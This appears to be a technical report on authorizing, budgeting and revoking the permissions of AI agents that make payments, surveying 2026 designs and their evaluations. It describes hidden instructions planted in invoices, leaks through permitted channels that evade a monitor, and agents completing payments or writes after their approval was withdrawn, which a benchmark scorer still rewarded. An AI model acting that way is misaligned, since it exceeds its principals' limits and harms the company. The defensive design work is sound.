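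*Macaroons* (2014), by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, describes this for bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them. A macaroon carries caveats, which restrict when, where, by whom and for what purpose a service should accept it. The bank would first compute a signature from a secret key and the credential's identifier. To add the caveat "only supplier S-117", the holder uses the current signature as the key for computing a new one over the caveat, and passes on only the new signature. Any holder can do this without contacting the bank, which can verify the final signature because it knows the original key and can repeat the whole chain. A recipient cannot remove the caveat, because that would require the earlier signature, which cannot be worked out from the later one.

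*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies attenuation to agents that share work. Each grant has a holder, a purpose, sets of permitted data labels, operations and destinations, and a limit on how many more times the holder's authority may be passed on. A child grant is valid only if its purpose falls within the parent's, each of its sets is contained in the parent's, and its limit is lower. A monitor outside the model checks these conditions at each delegation and checks every later action against the child's grant. If the assistant asked a second agent to format a payment report for the clerk, that agent could send the report only to the clerk, even if an invoice contained a hidden instruction to send it elsewhere.

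Tran-Truong and colleagues planted such instructions in 45 test cases. Two small open models proposed the attacker's action in most of them (Qwen2.5-7B in 42 and Llama-3.2-3B in 44), and the monitor blocked every one. This mostly shows that the monitor enforces its own rules, since every attack involved an action outside the grant. In longer conversations with the Qwen model, information leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it, and all the harmless tasks still finished.

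All nine leaks came from a code-review task whose permitted destination, a public comment, was visible to outsiders. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any monitor that ignores the content and volume of what an agent sends. Such a monitor treats a harmless comment and one that contains a secret alike, so if it permits one, it permits the other. The result also depends on the original grant. When they added one external web address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

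The most serious gap for the accounts office is that these grants contain no amounts. A sub-agent permitted to pay supplier S-117 could pay €4 or €4,000, once or fifty times. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) includes quantity and time in its rule, so a child's budget may not exceed what remains of the parent's, and its grant may not outlast the parent's.

If an agent asks to pass on more permission or budget than it has, the system could refuse the request or reduce it without saying so. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that create other agents, always refuses. This seems right, because a sub-agent that expects €600 and receives €350 without being told may start work it cannot finish, and the log would not record that its parent had asked for too much.

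### Two purchasers, each within its limit

Suppose the company gives the assistant a separate task of equipping a new office for at most €500. The assistant delegates the furniture to one purchasing agent and the electronics to another, with a limit of €300 each. Both limits are below €500, so each grant is properly attenuated. One agent buys chairs for €280 and the other buys a monitor for €290. Both stay within their own limits, but together they spend €570, which is €70 more than the company allowed.

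The attenuation rule checks each child against its parent but not against the other child. *Bounded Agents* (2026), for example, gives a chain of agents six ceilings, including ones on irreversible effects and computing cost, and each ceiling can only fall from one agent to the next. Lowering the ceilings along each branch does not by itself limit the total across two branches. The system also tracks what agents have already done, but Zhou and Zhang note that its result about combined actions assumes that admission decisions are made one at a time.

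*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a similar case in which agents take three actions under an authorization for two, although every allocation looked reasonable to the agent that made it. It also cites a record of 63 budget overruns in production systems.

The missing rule is that the children's limits must add up to no more than the parent has left:

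b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

One way to enforce a shared budget is to split it. In *Concordat* (2026), software for coordinating agents, a child agent's allowance comes out of its parent's, so the two can't spend the same money. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent holding €500 could have given a child −€200 and been left with €700. The deduction and the new allowance also have to happen in one step. If the program created the child's €300 allowance and crashed before reducing the parent's budget, both agents would hold that money.

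Splitting a budget can leave money with an agent that doesn't need it. If each agent has €250, the first cannot buy the €280 chairs even if the second finds a monitor for €200, although the combined price of €480 is within the task's limit. Alternatively, both agents can draw on one €500 budget and reserve money from it for each purchase. The slower agent may then find nothing left, and neither can buy anything without reaching the ledger. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, reserves each child's limit from its parent's budget and also records every purchase against the parent. It sends all approval requests to the human principal, so a parent agent cannot approve its own child's purchase.

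Agents can overspend even when their budgets are allocated correctly. *Agent Contracts* (2026) tested the sum rule with three agents on 50 research topics and found no violations. But in one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) used 56,000 before the system stopped it. A 40% overrun may be tolerable for computing costs, but the system has to check a payment against the budget before sending the money.

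### Signed purchase mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* delegates limited authority for online shopping through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. When the user will be absent, the agent drafts an open mandate that contains constraints and the agent's own public key. The user approves it on a trusted surface, a screen whose software must not involve a language model. Once the agent has found something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that one purchase, and a digest ties this mandate to the shop's signed checkout. The provider of the payment credentials verifies the signatures and tests every constraint with ordinary code.

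In the specification's example, the open mandate allows up to $200 at one shop for one hour, and the agent closes it with a $199 purchase. Unlike a plain bearer credential, a stolen open mandate is useless without the agent's private key.

UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains how shops can already advertise support for these mandates through the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related shopping standard. This does not show how many shops do so. AP2 assumes an online checkout, so it would not work for supplier invoices as it stands, but the accounts office could copy its structure. An open mandate could cover payments of up to €300 to listed suppliers, and the finance manager could sign a closed mandate for each larger payment.

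A signature fixes a mandate's terms but does not track spending under it. AP2's budget constraint adds the new amount to everything paid earlier under the same mandate and compares the sum with the maximum, so someone has to keep a running total, but the constraint's definition does not specify who. Under AP2, the agent is supposed to narrow an open mandate after each successful use, but AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a party that verifies payments should keep the total. If two payment providers accepted the same mandate and each kept its own total, the agent could spend the budget twice.

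Version 0.2 leaves delegation from one agent to another out of scope. A company with two purchasing agents could sign a €300 mandate for each, and neither mandate would limit the agents' combined spending to €500.

### The price of a shared limit

Every solution to these problems needs one consistent record of what remains. AADP allows several copies of the decision point, but they must behave as if they shared a single ledger that handles one request at a time. If two copies can each reserve the same €350, the system does not conform.

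On a single machine, Saha's reference implementation takes about half a millisecond to decide on an action and record its result. It handles roughly 1,900 actions a second, far more than an accounts office needs. These figures exclude the delay added to every payment by keeping copies in different places in agreement. If the connection between the copies fails, at least one of them has to stop permitting payments that count towards the budget.

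A company could avoid some of that by dividing the limit in advance, giving each of two copies €500 so that either could continue alone during a failure. But this brings back the problem of a split budget. The copy that receives the €400 and €450 invoices would have to refuse one while the other copy still had €500 to spend.

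## Revoked permission: what ends, and how soon everyone knows

Suppose the company ends the assistant's authority to pay suppliers at noon, before the €400 payment has gone out. The invoice has the finance manager's approval and fits within the daily limit, but an approval and a budget are worth nothing without a grant. From noon the decision point has to refuse every new payment, and every sub-agent or outside service that still relies on the grant has to find out that it has ended. (Payments already sent to the bank are a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

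### The states of a grant

| State | Meaning | In the accounts office | How the authority can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The agent may use the grant within its limits | An ordinary working day | |
| Suspended | The grant exists, but the agent may not use it for now | The company is looking into an odd invoice | An authorized person lifts the suspension |
| Expired | The grant reached the end date it was issued with | The grant ran until 30 September | The company issues a new grant |
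| Revoked | Someone withdrew the grant before its end date | The company ends the assistant's authority at noon | The company issues a new grant |
| Superseded | A newer version has replaced the grant | The company raises the daily limit to €1,100 | The agent uses the new version |

A superseded grant needs a link to its successor so that the ledger carries over. If the company raised the limit by revoking one grant and issuing an unlinked one, the assistant would have the full €1,100 to spend, even though it had already paid €250 that morning.

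Suspension and revocation both block the payment, but they are different states. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for chains of agents, separates the authority that a delegation confers from the part an agent can currently exercise. A suspension reduces only the second. The difference matters most for authority the holder has passed on. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) defines two rules for such grants. Under the "persistent-edge" rule, grants made by someone who has lost authority stay in the record and work again if that person regains it. Under the "cascading" rule, the system removes the grants, and someone has to issue them again.

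The first rule suits a suspension and the second suits a revocation. If the company revoked the finance manager's authority and restored it a year later, the persistent rule would revive every grant she had made, including a forgotten one to a purchasing agent.

### Why "revoked" is not "never granted"

The simplest program deletes a grant when it is revoked. The list of current permissions is then correct, but an auditor reviewing the morning's €250 payment finds no grant that authorized it and cannot distinguish it from a payment that bypassed the check.

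Deleting the entry is also unsafe if the grant was a signed credential, because copies of the credential still carry a valid signature. A bank that finds no entry might conclude that its records are out of date and accept a copy. If the entry is marked "revoked" instead, the bank can tell that the grant has ended.

Choi and colleagues give a third reason, which concerns future decisions. Suppose the finance manager has authorized a payment agent. In one case, that is the agent's only authority. In the other, the company has also authorized the agent directly. The agent can do the same things in both cases until the company revokes the finance manager's authority. Then the agent must stop in the first case but may continue in the second. A list of who may do what before the revocation would be the same in both cases, so the record has to include who granted what to whom.

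Choi and colleagues also calculate how much a system must store to track one permission among N people and agents below the company. About N bits are enough if nobody can ever revoke anything, while the persistent-edge rule requires about N². For 20 people and agents, that is about 20 bits versus 400, and a database can easily store either. A later section covers whether a model can keep such a record in its own notes.

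### What a revocation record contains

A record of the noon withdrawal might look like this, with invented identifiers:

```
{
  "revocation": "R-12",
  "sequence": 4071,
  "grants": ["G-7"],
  "revoked_by": "director",
  "recorded_at": "2026-10-07T11:58:10Z",
  "effective_at": "2026-10-07T12:00:00Z",
  "passed_on_authority": "ends unless independently supported",
  "reason": "payments return to staff"
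}
```

The record identifies a grant rather than the agent because the agent may hold other grants that should continue, such as permission to read invoices. It can list several grants because some withdrawals must take effect at the same time.

The decision point has to check that the person named in `revoked_by` had the right to revoke. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes rules under which people can revoke only the privileges they themselves granted. An accounts office would also want a named deputy who can at least suspend a grant when the person who made it is away.

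The effective time of a revocation separates authorized payments from unauthorized ones, so if it is noon, everything the assistant paid before then remains authorized. If the company discovers at noon that something went wrong at nine, it should mark the morning's payments for investigation and keep noon as the effective time. If it backdated the revocation, the log would falsely record that the decision point had permitted payments without an active grant.

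The sequence number shows which revocations a service had received when it acted. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for controlling agents that change computer infrastructure, distributes revocations in signed, numbered versions, and the component that executes actions records which version it used for each decision. If a payment went out at 12:01 under version 4070 and the revocation came in a later version, a reviewer can see that the component had not yet received it.

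### Authority that was passed on

Suppose two people in the company, the finance manager and the treasurer, each hold their own authority to approve agents for payment work. The day goes like this:

- 9:00: The finance manager authorizes a payment agent and lets it pass the authority on.
- 10:00: The payment agent authorizes a batch agent to send payment files to the bank.
- 11:00: The treasurer gives the payment agent the same authority, also with the right to pass it on.
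- 12:00: The finance manager withdraws her grant.

The crudest rule, a tree cascade, ends the withdrawn grant and everything below it. Both agents stop, although the treasurer still wants the payment agent to work.

Griffiths and Wade wrote their cascading revocation rules for System R, an early relational database. Under these rules, the permissions after a withdrawal must be as if the withdrawn grant had never been made. The payment agent keeps its authority because the treasurer also granted it independently. The batch agent loses its authority because, without the finance manager's grant, the payment agent would have had no authority to pass on at 10:00.

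The algorithm uses timestamps to get this result. It finds the earliest grant that the payment agent still holds with the right to pass it on (11:00), revokes everything the payment agent granted before that time, and repeats the procedure for each agent affected. If the treasurer had acted at 9:30, the batch agent would have kept its authority. The timestamps also expose circular support, where two agents have granted each other the same permission. A program that checked only whether each agent had another source would let both keep the permission.

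Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for networks of agents that ignores the order of events. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of grants leads to it from a trusted starting point, here the company. If G is the set of all grants and e is the withdrawn one, the agents that lose authority are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is everyone the company's authority can reach through the grants in G, and the backslash means "without". The program lists everyone reachable before the withdrawal, removes from the list those still reachable afterwards, and stops everyone left on it. The path from the company through the treasurer to the payment agent and then to the batch agent is intact, so neither agent stops.

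Griffiths and Wade knew that a person might want the opposite. The finance manager cannot predict the effect of withdrawing her grant, because it depends on grants by other people that she may not be able to see. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label a grant. If the payment agent passes authority on under the same label, withdrawing the finance manager's grant also ends the authority it passed on, even if the payment agent holds other authority.

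| Rule | Payment agent | Batch agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tree cascade | Stops | Stops |
| Griffiths and Wade, ordinary grants | Continues | Stops, because its grant is older than the treasurer's |
| Griffiths and Wade, labelled grants | Continues | Stops, even if the treasurer acted first |
| VERA | Continues | Continues |

VERA's rule avoids interrupting legitimate work, but it leaves the treasurer as the only person authorizing a batch agent she may never have heard of. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds a useful safeguard by tying each piece of continuing work to one source of authority. If that source ends, the system must explicitly move the work to another source that is sufficient by itself. For payments, the company could require the treasurer to confirm the move.

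Another option is to revoke without cascading. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a way to revoke one user's privilege without also revoking the grants that depend on it. This could suit a finance manager who changes jobs, if the grants she made were sound. Someone still in the post should then take responsibility for them.

### Two withdrawals at once, and two signatures

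Suppose the finance manager and the treasurer both withdraw their grants at noon. A program that handles each withdrawal separately finds that the payment agent still has permission through the treasurer if the manager withdraws, and through the manager if the treasurer withdraws. Even when the two results are combined, nobody is told to stop. The program must either remove both grants before checking who still has permission, or process the withdrawals one after the other, starting the second calculation from the result of the first.

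Liu and colleagues tested this mistake on 39,991 sets of two to four simultaneous withdrawals in random networks. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. Real companies don't have random networks, but simultaneous withdrawals are most likely in an emergency, when a missed agent does the most harm.

VERA treats the two sources as alternatives, so either is enough to authorize the agent. If the company required both the finance manager and the treasurer to authorize a payment agent, one withdrawal should end its authority, but VERA's formula would still treat the agent as authorized. Zhu and Wang handle both rules by listing the smallest sets of sources that are enough. These are {manager} and {treasurer} if either can authorize the agent, or {manager, treasurer} if both must. After the manager withdraws, {treasurer} is still enough under the first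 rule, but no complete set remains under the second.

If grants have budgets, the ledger also has to record which grant each payment drew on. If each officer had granted the payment agent €500 a day and one withdrew that grant, the surviving path would show that the agent may still pay, but not how much it has left to spend.

### Agents in another organization

If the batch agent belongs to the bank, the company's register may not list it, and a cascade limited to the company's systems will miss it. VERA therefore has each organization sign the grants and revocations it makes, so the bank can work out the consequences from evidence it already holds. Each agent's operator also signs a list of every grant the agent has accepted. Without this list, someone could make a working agent appear cut off by omitting the path that still supports it. The revocation log has numbered, linked checkpoints,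 so a bank that has seen the latest one can reject an older copy of the log.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 workflow cases in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. A tree cascade stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of the withdrawals, and a cascade confined to one organization did so in 49.0%. VERA did so every time, but its own rule defines which agents should stop, so its score shows only that the software works. The other two percentages depend on how often agents in these workflows had several sources of authority or crossed organizational boundaries. Liu and colleagues built the workflows themselves, so those percentages may not hold elsewhere.

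### When the user changes part of an instruction

People often want to change a grant rather than end it. The clerk might tell the assistant to pay the €400 invoice next week and leave the other two as they are. A system that kept all its earlier permissions might pay on the old date, and one that discarded them all would ask again about the two invoices that had not changed.

The *Authorization Closure Graph*, the customer-service system that distinguishes missing facts from missing approvals, stores each instruction, fact and computed result as a separate item with a version number. Each computed result lists the versions of the items it came from. `REVISE` replaces an instruction and `REVOKE` withdraws one. Only an authenticated response from the user can trigger either. The system then invalidates whatever depended on that instruction and leaves the rest unchanged.

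In its example, a user is booking flights for two passengers, A and B, and changes the date for B. The flight chosen for B is no longer valid, but everything the user approved for A remains valid. The new fare for B is $120, above the user's $100 limit, so the system asks the user to raise the limit for B's booking only. The system checks every version number again just before it sends the booking.

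An approval ends when the details it covers change, even if someone later changes them back. If a supplier's bank account changed at 11:40 and changed back at 11:50, the finance manager would have to approve the €400 payment again, although the details match what she approved at 11:30. Asking her again is justified here because an account that changes twice in ten minutes is worth checking.

The system's developers tested it on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks with each of three current models, while another model played the customer. With no safeguard, the agents made at least one unauthorized or prohibited change in 75 of the 492 runs. The best of three other safeguards reduced this to 41, and the *Authorization Closure Graph* reduced it to 8. It also had the highest share of tasks completed safely in five of the six combinations of model and domain. In the sixth, retail tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash,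 the agent with no safeguard completed slightly more tasks safely (86.8% against 85.1%). Each task ran only once per setup, so a different outcome on one airline task would change a result by two percentage points.

A second test used 936 constructed cases to isolate the effect of changed instructions. A version that reused old approvals acted wrongly in 702 cases. A version that cancelled every permission after any change never acted wrongly, but with a limit of four questions it reached the right outcome in only 37.5% of cases, against 91.7% for the full system. With a limit of sixteen, the figures were 79.2% and 100%. The cases were built around the kinds of change this system handles, so they show how the mechanism works but don't measure how much an ordinary office would gain. The system also relies on developers' rules to determine what each permission depends on. If nobody has recorded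 that a payment depends on the supplier's bank account, changing the account won't invalidate the permission to pay.

### How the news travels

Even a correct revocation record has no effect on a service that hasn't received it. There are four common ways to stop a service from relying on an old grant.

| Method | How the service finds out | What sets the delay | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
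| Short lifetimes | The token expires and the issuer refuses to renew it | The token's lifetime | The authority ends by itself |
| Asking at each use (OAuth introspection) | The service asks the issuer whether the token is still active | The time for one query, plus any caching | The service must refuse or rely on an old answer |
| A published status list | The service regularly downloads a list of withdrawn tokens | How often the issuer updates the list and the service fetches it | The service uses its last copy until that copy is too old |
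| A pushed signal (CAEP, an OpenID standard) | The issuer sends a message when access changes | The delivery time | The service hears nothing and may assume that nothing has changed |

Published revocation lists can be slow to update. *zk-X509* (2026), a proposal for using existing identity certificates on blockchains, reports that certificate revocation lists are usually updated every 24 hours, though some Korean issuers take up to 72 hours. It also describes an attack in which the holder of a revoked certificate presents an older list that has not yet expired. The service should therefore fetch the list itself and never accept one from the agent it is checking.

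Checking permission at each use gives the most current answer, but services often store the answer to save time. In 1976, for example, System R checked a user's authority over a table once per transaction, so a later revocation had no effect until the transaction ended. That was reasonable when transactions were short. If an agent's task counted as one transaction, a task that ran all day could keep using authority the company had revoked at noon.

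Pushed signals need a backup because the recipient cannot tell a lost message from no message. One backup is the "heartbeat-bound" credential described in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), which lets a sub-agent keep working only while its parent regularly proves that it is still active. If the company shuts down the parent, the sub-agents stop within a known time even if nobody can reach them. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* requires a limit on how long a service may store revocation information, and its executing component refuses high-consequence actions if it cannot get a fresh copy.

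### How many calls can run on stale authority

Suppose an agent makes v calls a second with a token that lasts TTL seconds ("time to live"), and news of a revocation takes d seconds to reach the service that renews tokens. In the worst case, this service renews the token just before the news arrives. The token then works for another TTL seconds, so the agent can use it until TTL + d seconds after the revocation. The number of calls it can make in that time is at most:

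v × (TTL + d)

If the accounts assistant makes one call every five seconds, its token lasts an hour, and news of a revocation takes 30 seconds to arrive, it can make 0.2 × (3,600 + 30) = 726 stale calls. An agent that copies customer records might make 100 calls a second with a one-minute token and a five-second delay, which allows 100 × (60 + 5) = 6,500 stale calls. That is about nine times as many, even though its token lasts one-sixtieth as long.

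The formula also shows that shortening the token's lifetime would help more than speeding up notice of the revocation. A one-minute token would cut the accounts assistant's calls after revocation from 726 to 18, while instant notice would prevent only 6.

The 726 calls can be of any kind, and most of the assistant's calls only read invoices. If every payment needs a fresh decision from a decision point that has the current record, the token's lifetime doesn't matter for payments. It matters again if the assistant can use the bank token directly through a tool such as `http_request`, because any of the 726 calls could then be a payment.

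### Limiting time or limiting the number of operations

If an agent works quickly, its credential could expire after a fixed number of operations instead of a fixed time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares the two limits. Under a limit of n operations, the agent has to renew its credential after every n operations, and the issuer refuses if it has revoked the grant. The agent can therefore perform at most n operations after the revocation, however fast it works.

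Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated this limit alongside pushed revocation, checks at regular intervals, and leases, which are credentials with a fixed lifetime. The simulation measures time in abstract steps called ticks. Parakhin ran each of the three scenarios ten times with each method. The table gives the average number of unauthorized operations, with each method's setting in brackets.

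| Method | Customer records: one agent, 100 operations a tick | Banking: ten agents, three levels of delegation | Anomaly: five agents, with a burst of 12 operations a tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 500 (5-tick delay) | 14.9 (10-tick delay) | 108 (10-tick delay) |
| Regular checks | 2,400 (every 23 ticks) | 35.3 (every 40 ticks) | 10.8 (every 10 ticks) |
| Lease | 6,000 (60 ticks) | 29.9 (120 ticks) | 2,950.8 (3,000 ticks) |
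| Operation limit | 50 (50 operations) | 32.3 (60 operations) | 16.0 (100 operations) |

The customer-records scenario has no randomness, so its results follow directly from the settings. A lease of 60 ticks at 100 operations a tick allows 6,000 operations, while the operation limit is set to 50, so the 120-fold difference comes from the sizes chosen for the two allowances. The benefit of the operation limit is that it doesn't depend on the agent's speed. If the agent worked ten times faster, the lease would allow 60,000 operations and the limit would still allow 50. The figure for regular checks matches Parakhin's formula only with a network delay of one tick. With the five ticks listed for the scenario, the formula gives 2,800.

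In the banking scenario, which is closest to the accounts office, the operation limit did no better than the lease. These agents act only about once every two ticks, so a limit of 60 operations takes a long time to run out. The timing also favoured the lease, which lasted 120 ticks and had only 20 left when the revocation came at tick 100. A revocation just after a renewal would have left almost the full 120.

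In the anomaly scenario, the simulation revokes access automatically when an agent's behaviour changes. Parakhin reports a 184-fold advantage for the operation limit over the lease, but the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so the lease could never expire. The ratio would have been larger in a longer simulation and smaller with a shorter lease.

Parakhin acknowledges that the simulations involve at most ten agents and leave out network failures. He also points out that an operation limit caps the number of operations but not the damage they do. An attacker who controls the agent can choose the 50 most harmful operations. The limit applies to each credential separately, so ten agents with 60 operations each could perform 600 in total.

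For a slow agent, an operation limit alone can be worse than a lease. If the accounts assistant makes three payments a day, a credential good for 50 payments lasts more than two weeks. A credential should have both an operation limit and a time limit, and end at whichever comes first. The operation limit adds modest overhead, since a limit of 50 means one renewal for every 50 operations. For financial operations, Parakhin recommends pushed revocation, which had the lowest figure in his banking scenario.

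None of these methods deletes information the agent already has. After noon the assistant can no longer pay suppliers, but their bank details may still be in its notes, and it could pass them to another agent that can pay. The company has to delete those notes separately.

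## Actions already under way when permission changes

The decision point refuses every new payment from noon, but it may have permitted the €400 payment at 11:59. If the enforcement point sends that payment at 12:01, the grant was active at the check but ended before the money left. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Agents tend to lengthen the gap between check and use, because they may read an approval, prepare a payment, and then wait for another tool or agent before paying.

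### What revocation can still prevent

Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of a revocation depends on how far the action has progressed. The €400 payment goes through six stages:

| Stage | Where the payment is | What ending the grant can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | In the model's plan, with no call yet | Prevent it, because the decision point will refuse the call |
| Permitted | The enforcement point has a permit but has not acted | Prevent it, if the enforcement point checks the grant again or the permit runs out first |
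| Queued | In the company's next batch for the bank | Prevent it, if the program that sends the batch checks each payment |
| Submitted | The bank has the request | Nothing by itself; the company must ask the bank to cancel |
| Confirmed | The bank has executed the payment | Nothing; the company needs a refund from the supplier |
| Delivered | The supplier has the money and the payment notice | Nothing; a refund may return the money but not the information in the notice |

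The assistant needs its bank token only to submit the request. Once the bank has accepted the request, it can finish the payment without further contact from the assistant. Cancelling the token at noon therefore blocks later requests but does not stop this payment.

Queued actions are easy to overlook when a grant is revoked. If a batch program sends the day's payments at 17:00 with its own bank credential, revoking the assistant's grant won't stop payments the assistant has already queued unless the program checks the grant behind each one before sending it.

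When the assistant emails a supplier's bank details to someone, the message can be delivered within a second of being permitted, and no later step can undo the disclosure. A company might accept a short gap between checking permission and making a payment it can still cancel, but it should check permission for a disclosure immediately before sending the message.

### Checking authority as the change is made

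*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization. An action commits when its effect becomes lasting, for example when a payment server writes the transfer to its database. Under the proposal, the service checks authority and makes the change in one indivisible step, so permission cannot be withdrawn between the check and the change.

The service needs a complete justification for the exact action, with up to five parts:

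- a grant that is still live and covers this action
- premises, meaning facts the approval relied on, such as the supplier's bank account, that are still true
- dependencies, meaning earlier steps that had to finish first
- a binding that shows the request is the one somebody authorized
- eligibility, meaning that nobody has cancelled this branch of the work

In symbols, where x is the current state together with the exact action and C is the set of justifications presented for it:

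CTA(x, C) ≡ ∃J ∈ C such that Valid(x, J)

One valid justification J is enough, so the payment can go ahead if one of two sufficient approvals remains.

When an action has several possible justifications, a program must not combine parts of different ones. Suppose the manager approves a payment to a supplier's old bank account. The account changes, and the treasurer approves the payment to the new one but later withdraws that approval. A program that checks each part separately finds an approval still in force (the manager's) and an approval that matches the current account (the treasurer's), so it pays, even though nobody whose approval is still in force agreed to pay the new account. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring every part to be labelled with the justification it belongs to. The error appeared only in cases built to test for it, not in the product faults discussed below.

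CommitGate, the software that implements the proposal, selects a complete justification before the service makes its own check. If approvals and payments belong to different services, the approval service issues a single-use pass for the exact action, and the payment service uses up the pass as it records the payment. Santos-Grueiro calls the pass a reservation, though it sets no money aside. An unused pass works until it expires, even if the approval is no longer valid. If the pass lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the payment can happen at most τ + 2ε seconds after the pass was issued. For a one-second pass and clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds, the maximum is 1.02 seconds.

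An outside bank is unlikely to check the company's grants, so submission is the last point at which the company can stop a payment. The enforcement point should therefore check the grant and mark the payment as sent in one step, then send it immediately. If the grant is withdrawn between marking and sending, the payment still goes out.

### A finished task can still be unauthorized

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all for faults since fixed, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as somebody rewriting an approved script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered. Fixing those twelve required matching actions to approvals more exactly, and closing the time gap between approval and action would not have been enough. Thirteen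 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such faults are.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, whose scorer checks only the final database. When the permission ended just before the first change, four of the five models tested made the change anyway in all three of their runs, and the scorer gave those runs full marks.

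The study therefore records authorization separately from success. In an *authorized completion*, the agent finishes the task with valid authority. In an *unauthorized commit*, it makes a change without that authority. In a *safe non-completion*, it withholds the change, and in a *missing-evidence abort*, it does so because a required part of the justification is missing. A fifth category, *infrastructure failure*, covers runs whose result nobody can interpret.

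One test used three small systems that managed web-page, support-ticket and multi-agent work. Each ran four authorized and four unauthorized cases under four defences:

| Defence | Authorized completions | Unauthorized commits | Safe non-completions | Missing-evidence aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A second look at the resource before writing | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Full check by the service as it writes | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
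| CommitGate plus the same full check | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

The second check caught only three of the twelve unauthorized cases. It missed forged evidence and every withdrawal made after the check. In another 300 runs, approvals and tickets were in separate services. Rereading both services before the write caught approvals that had already ended but missed those withdrawn after the reread. CommitGate with its single-use pass stopped the write in both cases.

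The zeros for the full check are unsurprising, because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. The models' behavior without that check is more informative. In 18 tasks on local services, the system prompt stated that a change was allowed only while its approval and conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how often each model finished the task without authority.

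| Model | No signal | A notice of the change | A tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. The first column partly reflects missing information, since the agents' reading tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. Even among those 14, GPT-5.6 Sol finished without authority 8 times and Gemma 13 times. The status tool helped only when a model used it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did after 34 of the 36 changes. Notices can also come too late. Qwen failed fifteen times despite notices, and in twelve of those cases it had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice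 could arrive.

LangChain's human-approval feature had the same gap. It shows a person the proposed call, waits for an answer, and then runs the call without checking whether anything changed during the wait. In 23 runs where something did change, it carried out 28 unauthorized writes. With Santos-Grueiro's adapter in place, it refused all 28.

In OpenHands, a system for coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and published the results. A publishing service that checked only the code's version accepted all twelve production releases after their approval had ended, while one that also checked the approval accepted none. In eleven of the twelve runs with the approval check, the agent instead published to a separately approved test site, as its instructions allowed. Naming a permitted alternative in advance helps.

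CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. False refusals could be a bigger problem than this delay. When sixteen workers tried to change the same ticket at once, only one succeeded, because its write changed the version number that the other fifteen approvals depended on. The company should therefore tie the €400 approval to the invoice and the supplier's bank account. If it tied the approval to a version number for the whole ledger, every payment would cancel the approvals for all the others.

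### One permit, one attempt, one report

AADP separates the decision from the report of its outcome. The decision point saves the permit and the budget reservation before it replies. The enforcement point sends its single report later, even if the attempt timed out or never happened. Saha forbids combining the two steps into one call because the decision point would then have to keep its records open during an action it doesn't control.

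A deadline on the permit limits the gap between check and use. If the permit for the €400 payment lasts 30 seconds, a revocation at noon can be too late to stop the payment only if the permit was issued in the previous 30 seconds. However, the deadline binds only the enforcement point, so a bank that receives the request in time may still execute the payment an hour later.

AADP releases reserved money if the deadline passes without a report, which is risky here. If the enforcement point sends the €400 payment and crashes before reporting it, the €400 becomes available again even though the bank may have paid it. It would be safer to release the money only when the enforcement point's saved records show that it never sent the request. *AID-Guard* (2026), another design for controlling agents' actions, makes this possible by saving a record of each attempt before sending anything over the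 network.

### Permitting once and paying once

A decision point controls its own ledger, so it can ensure that it permits a payment only once, but the bank may still pay twice or not at all because the ledger and the bank generally can't update their records in a single step. If the enforcement point records the payment and crashes before sending it, the ledger shows a payment that didn't happen. If it sends the payment and crashes before recording it, it may send the payment again after restarting.

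The usual remedy is to send the same identifier with every attempt at a payment. A bank that supports duplicate detection recognises the identifier and returns the first result without paying again.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that single-use credentials can still allow duplicate payments. If the bank pays but its reply gets lost, the agent may ask for permission again. The system rejects the old token but issues a new one, and the bank pays twice on a single approval.

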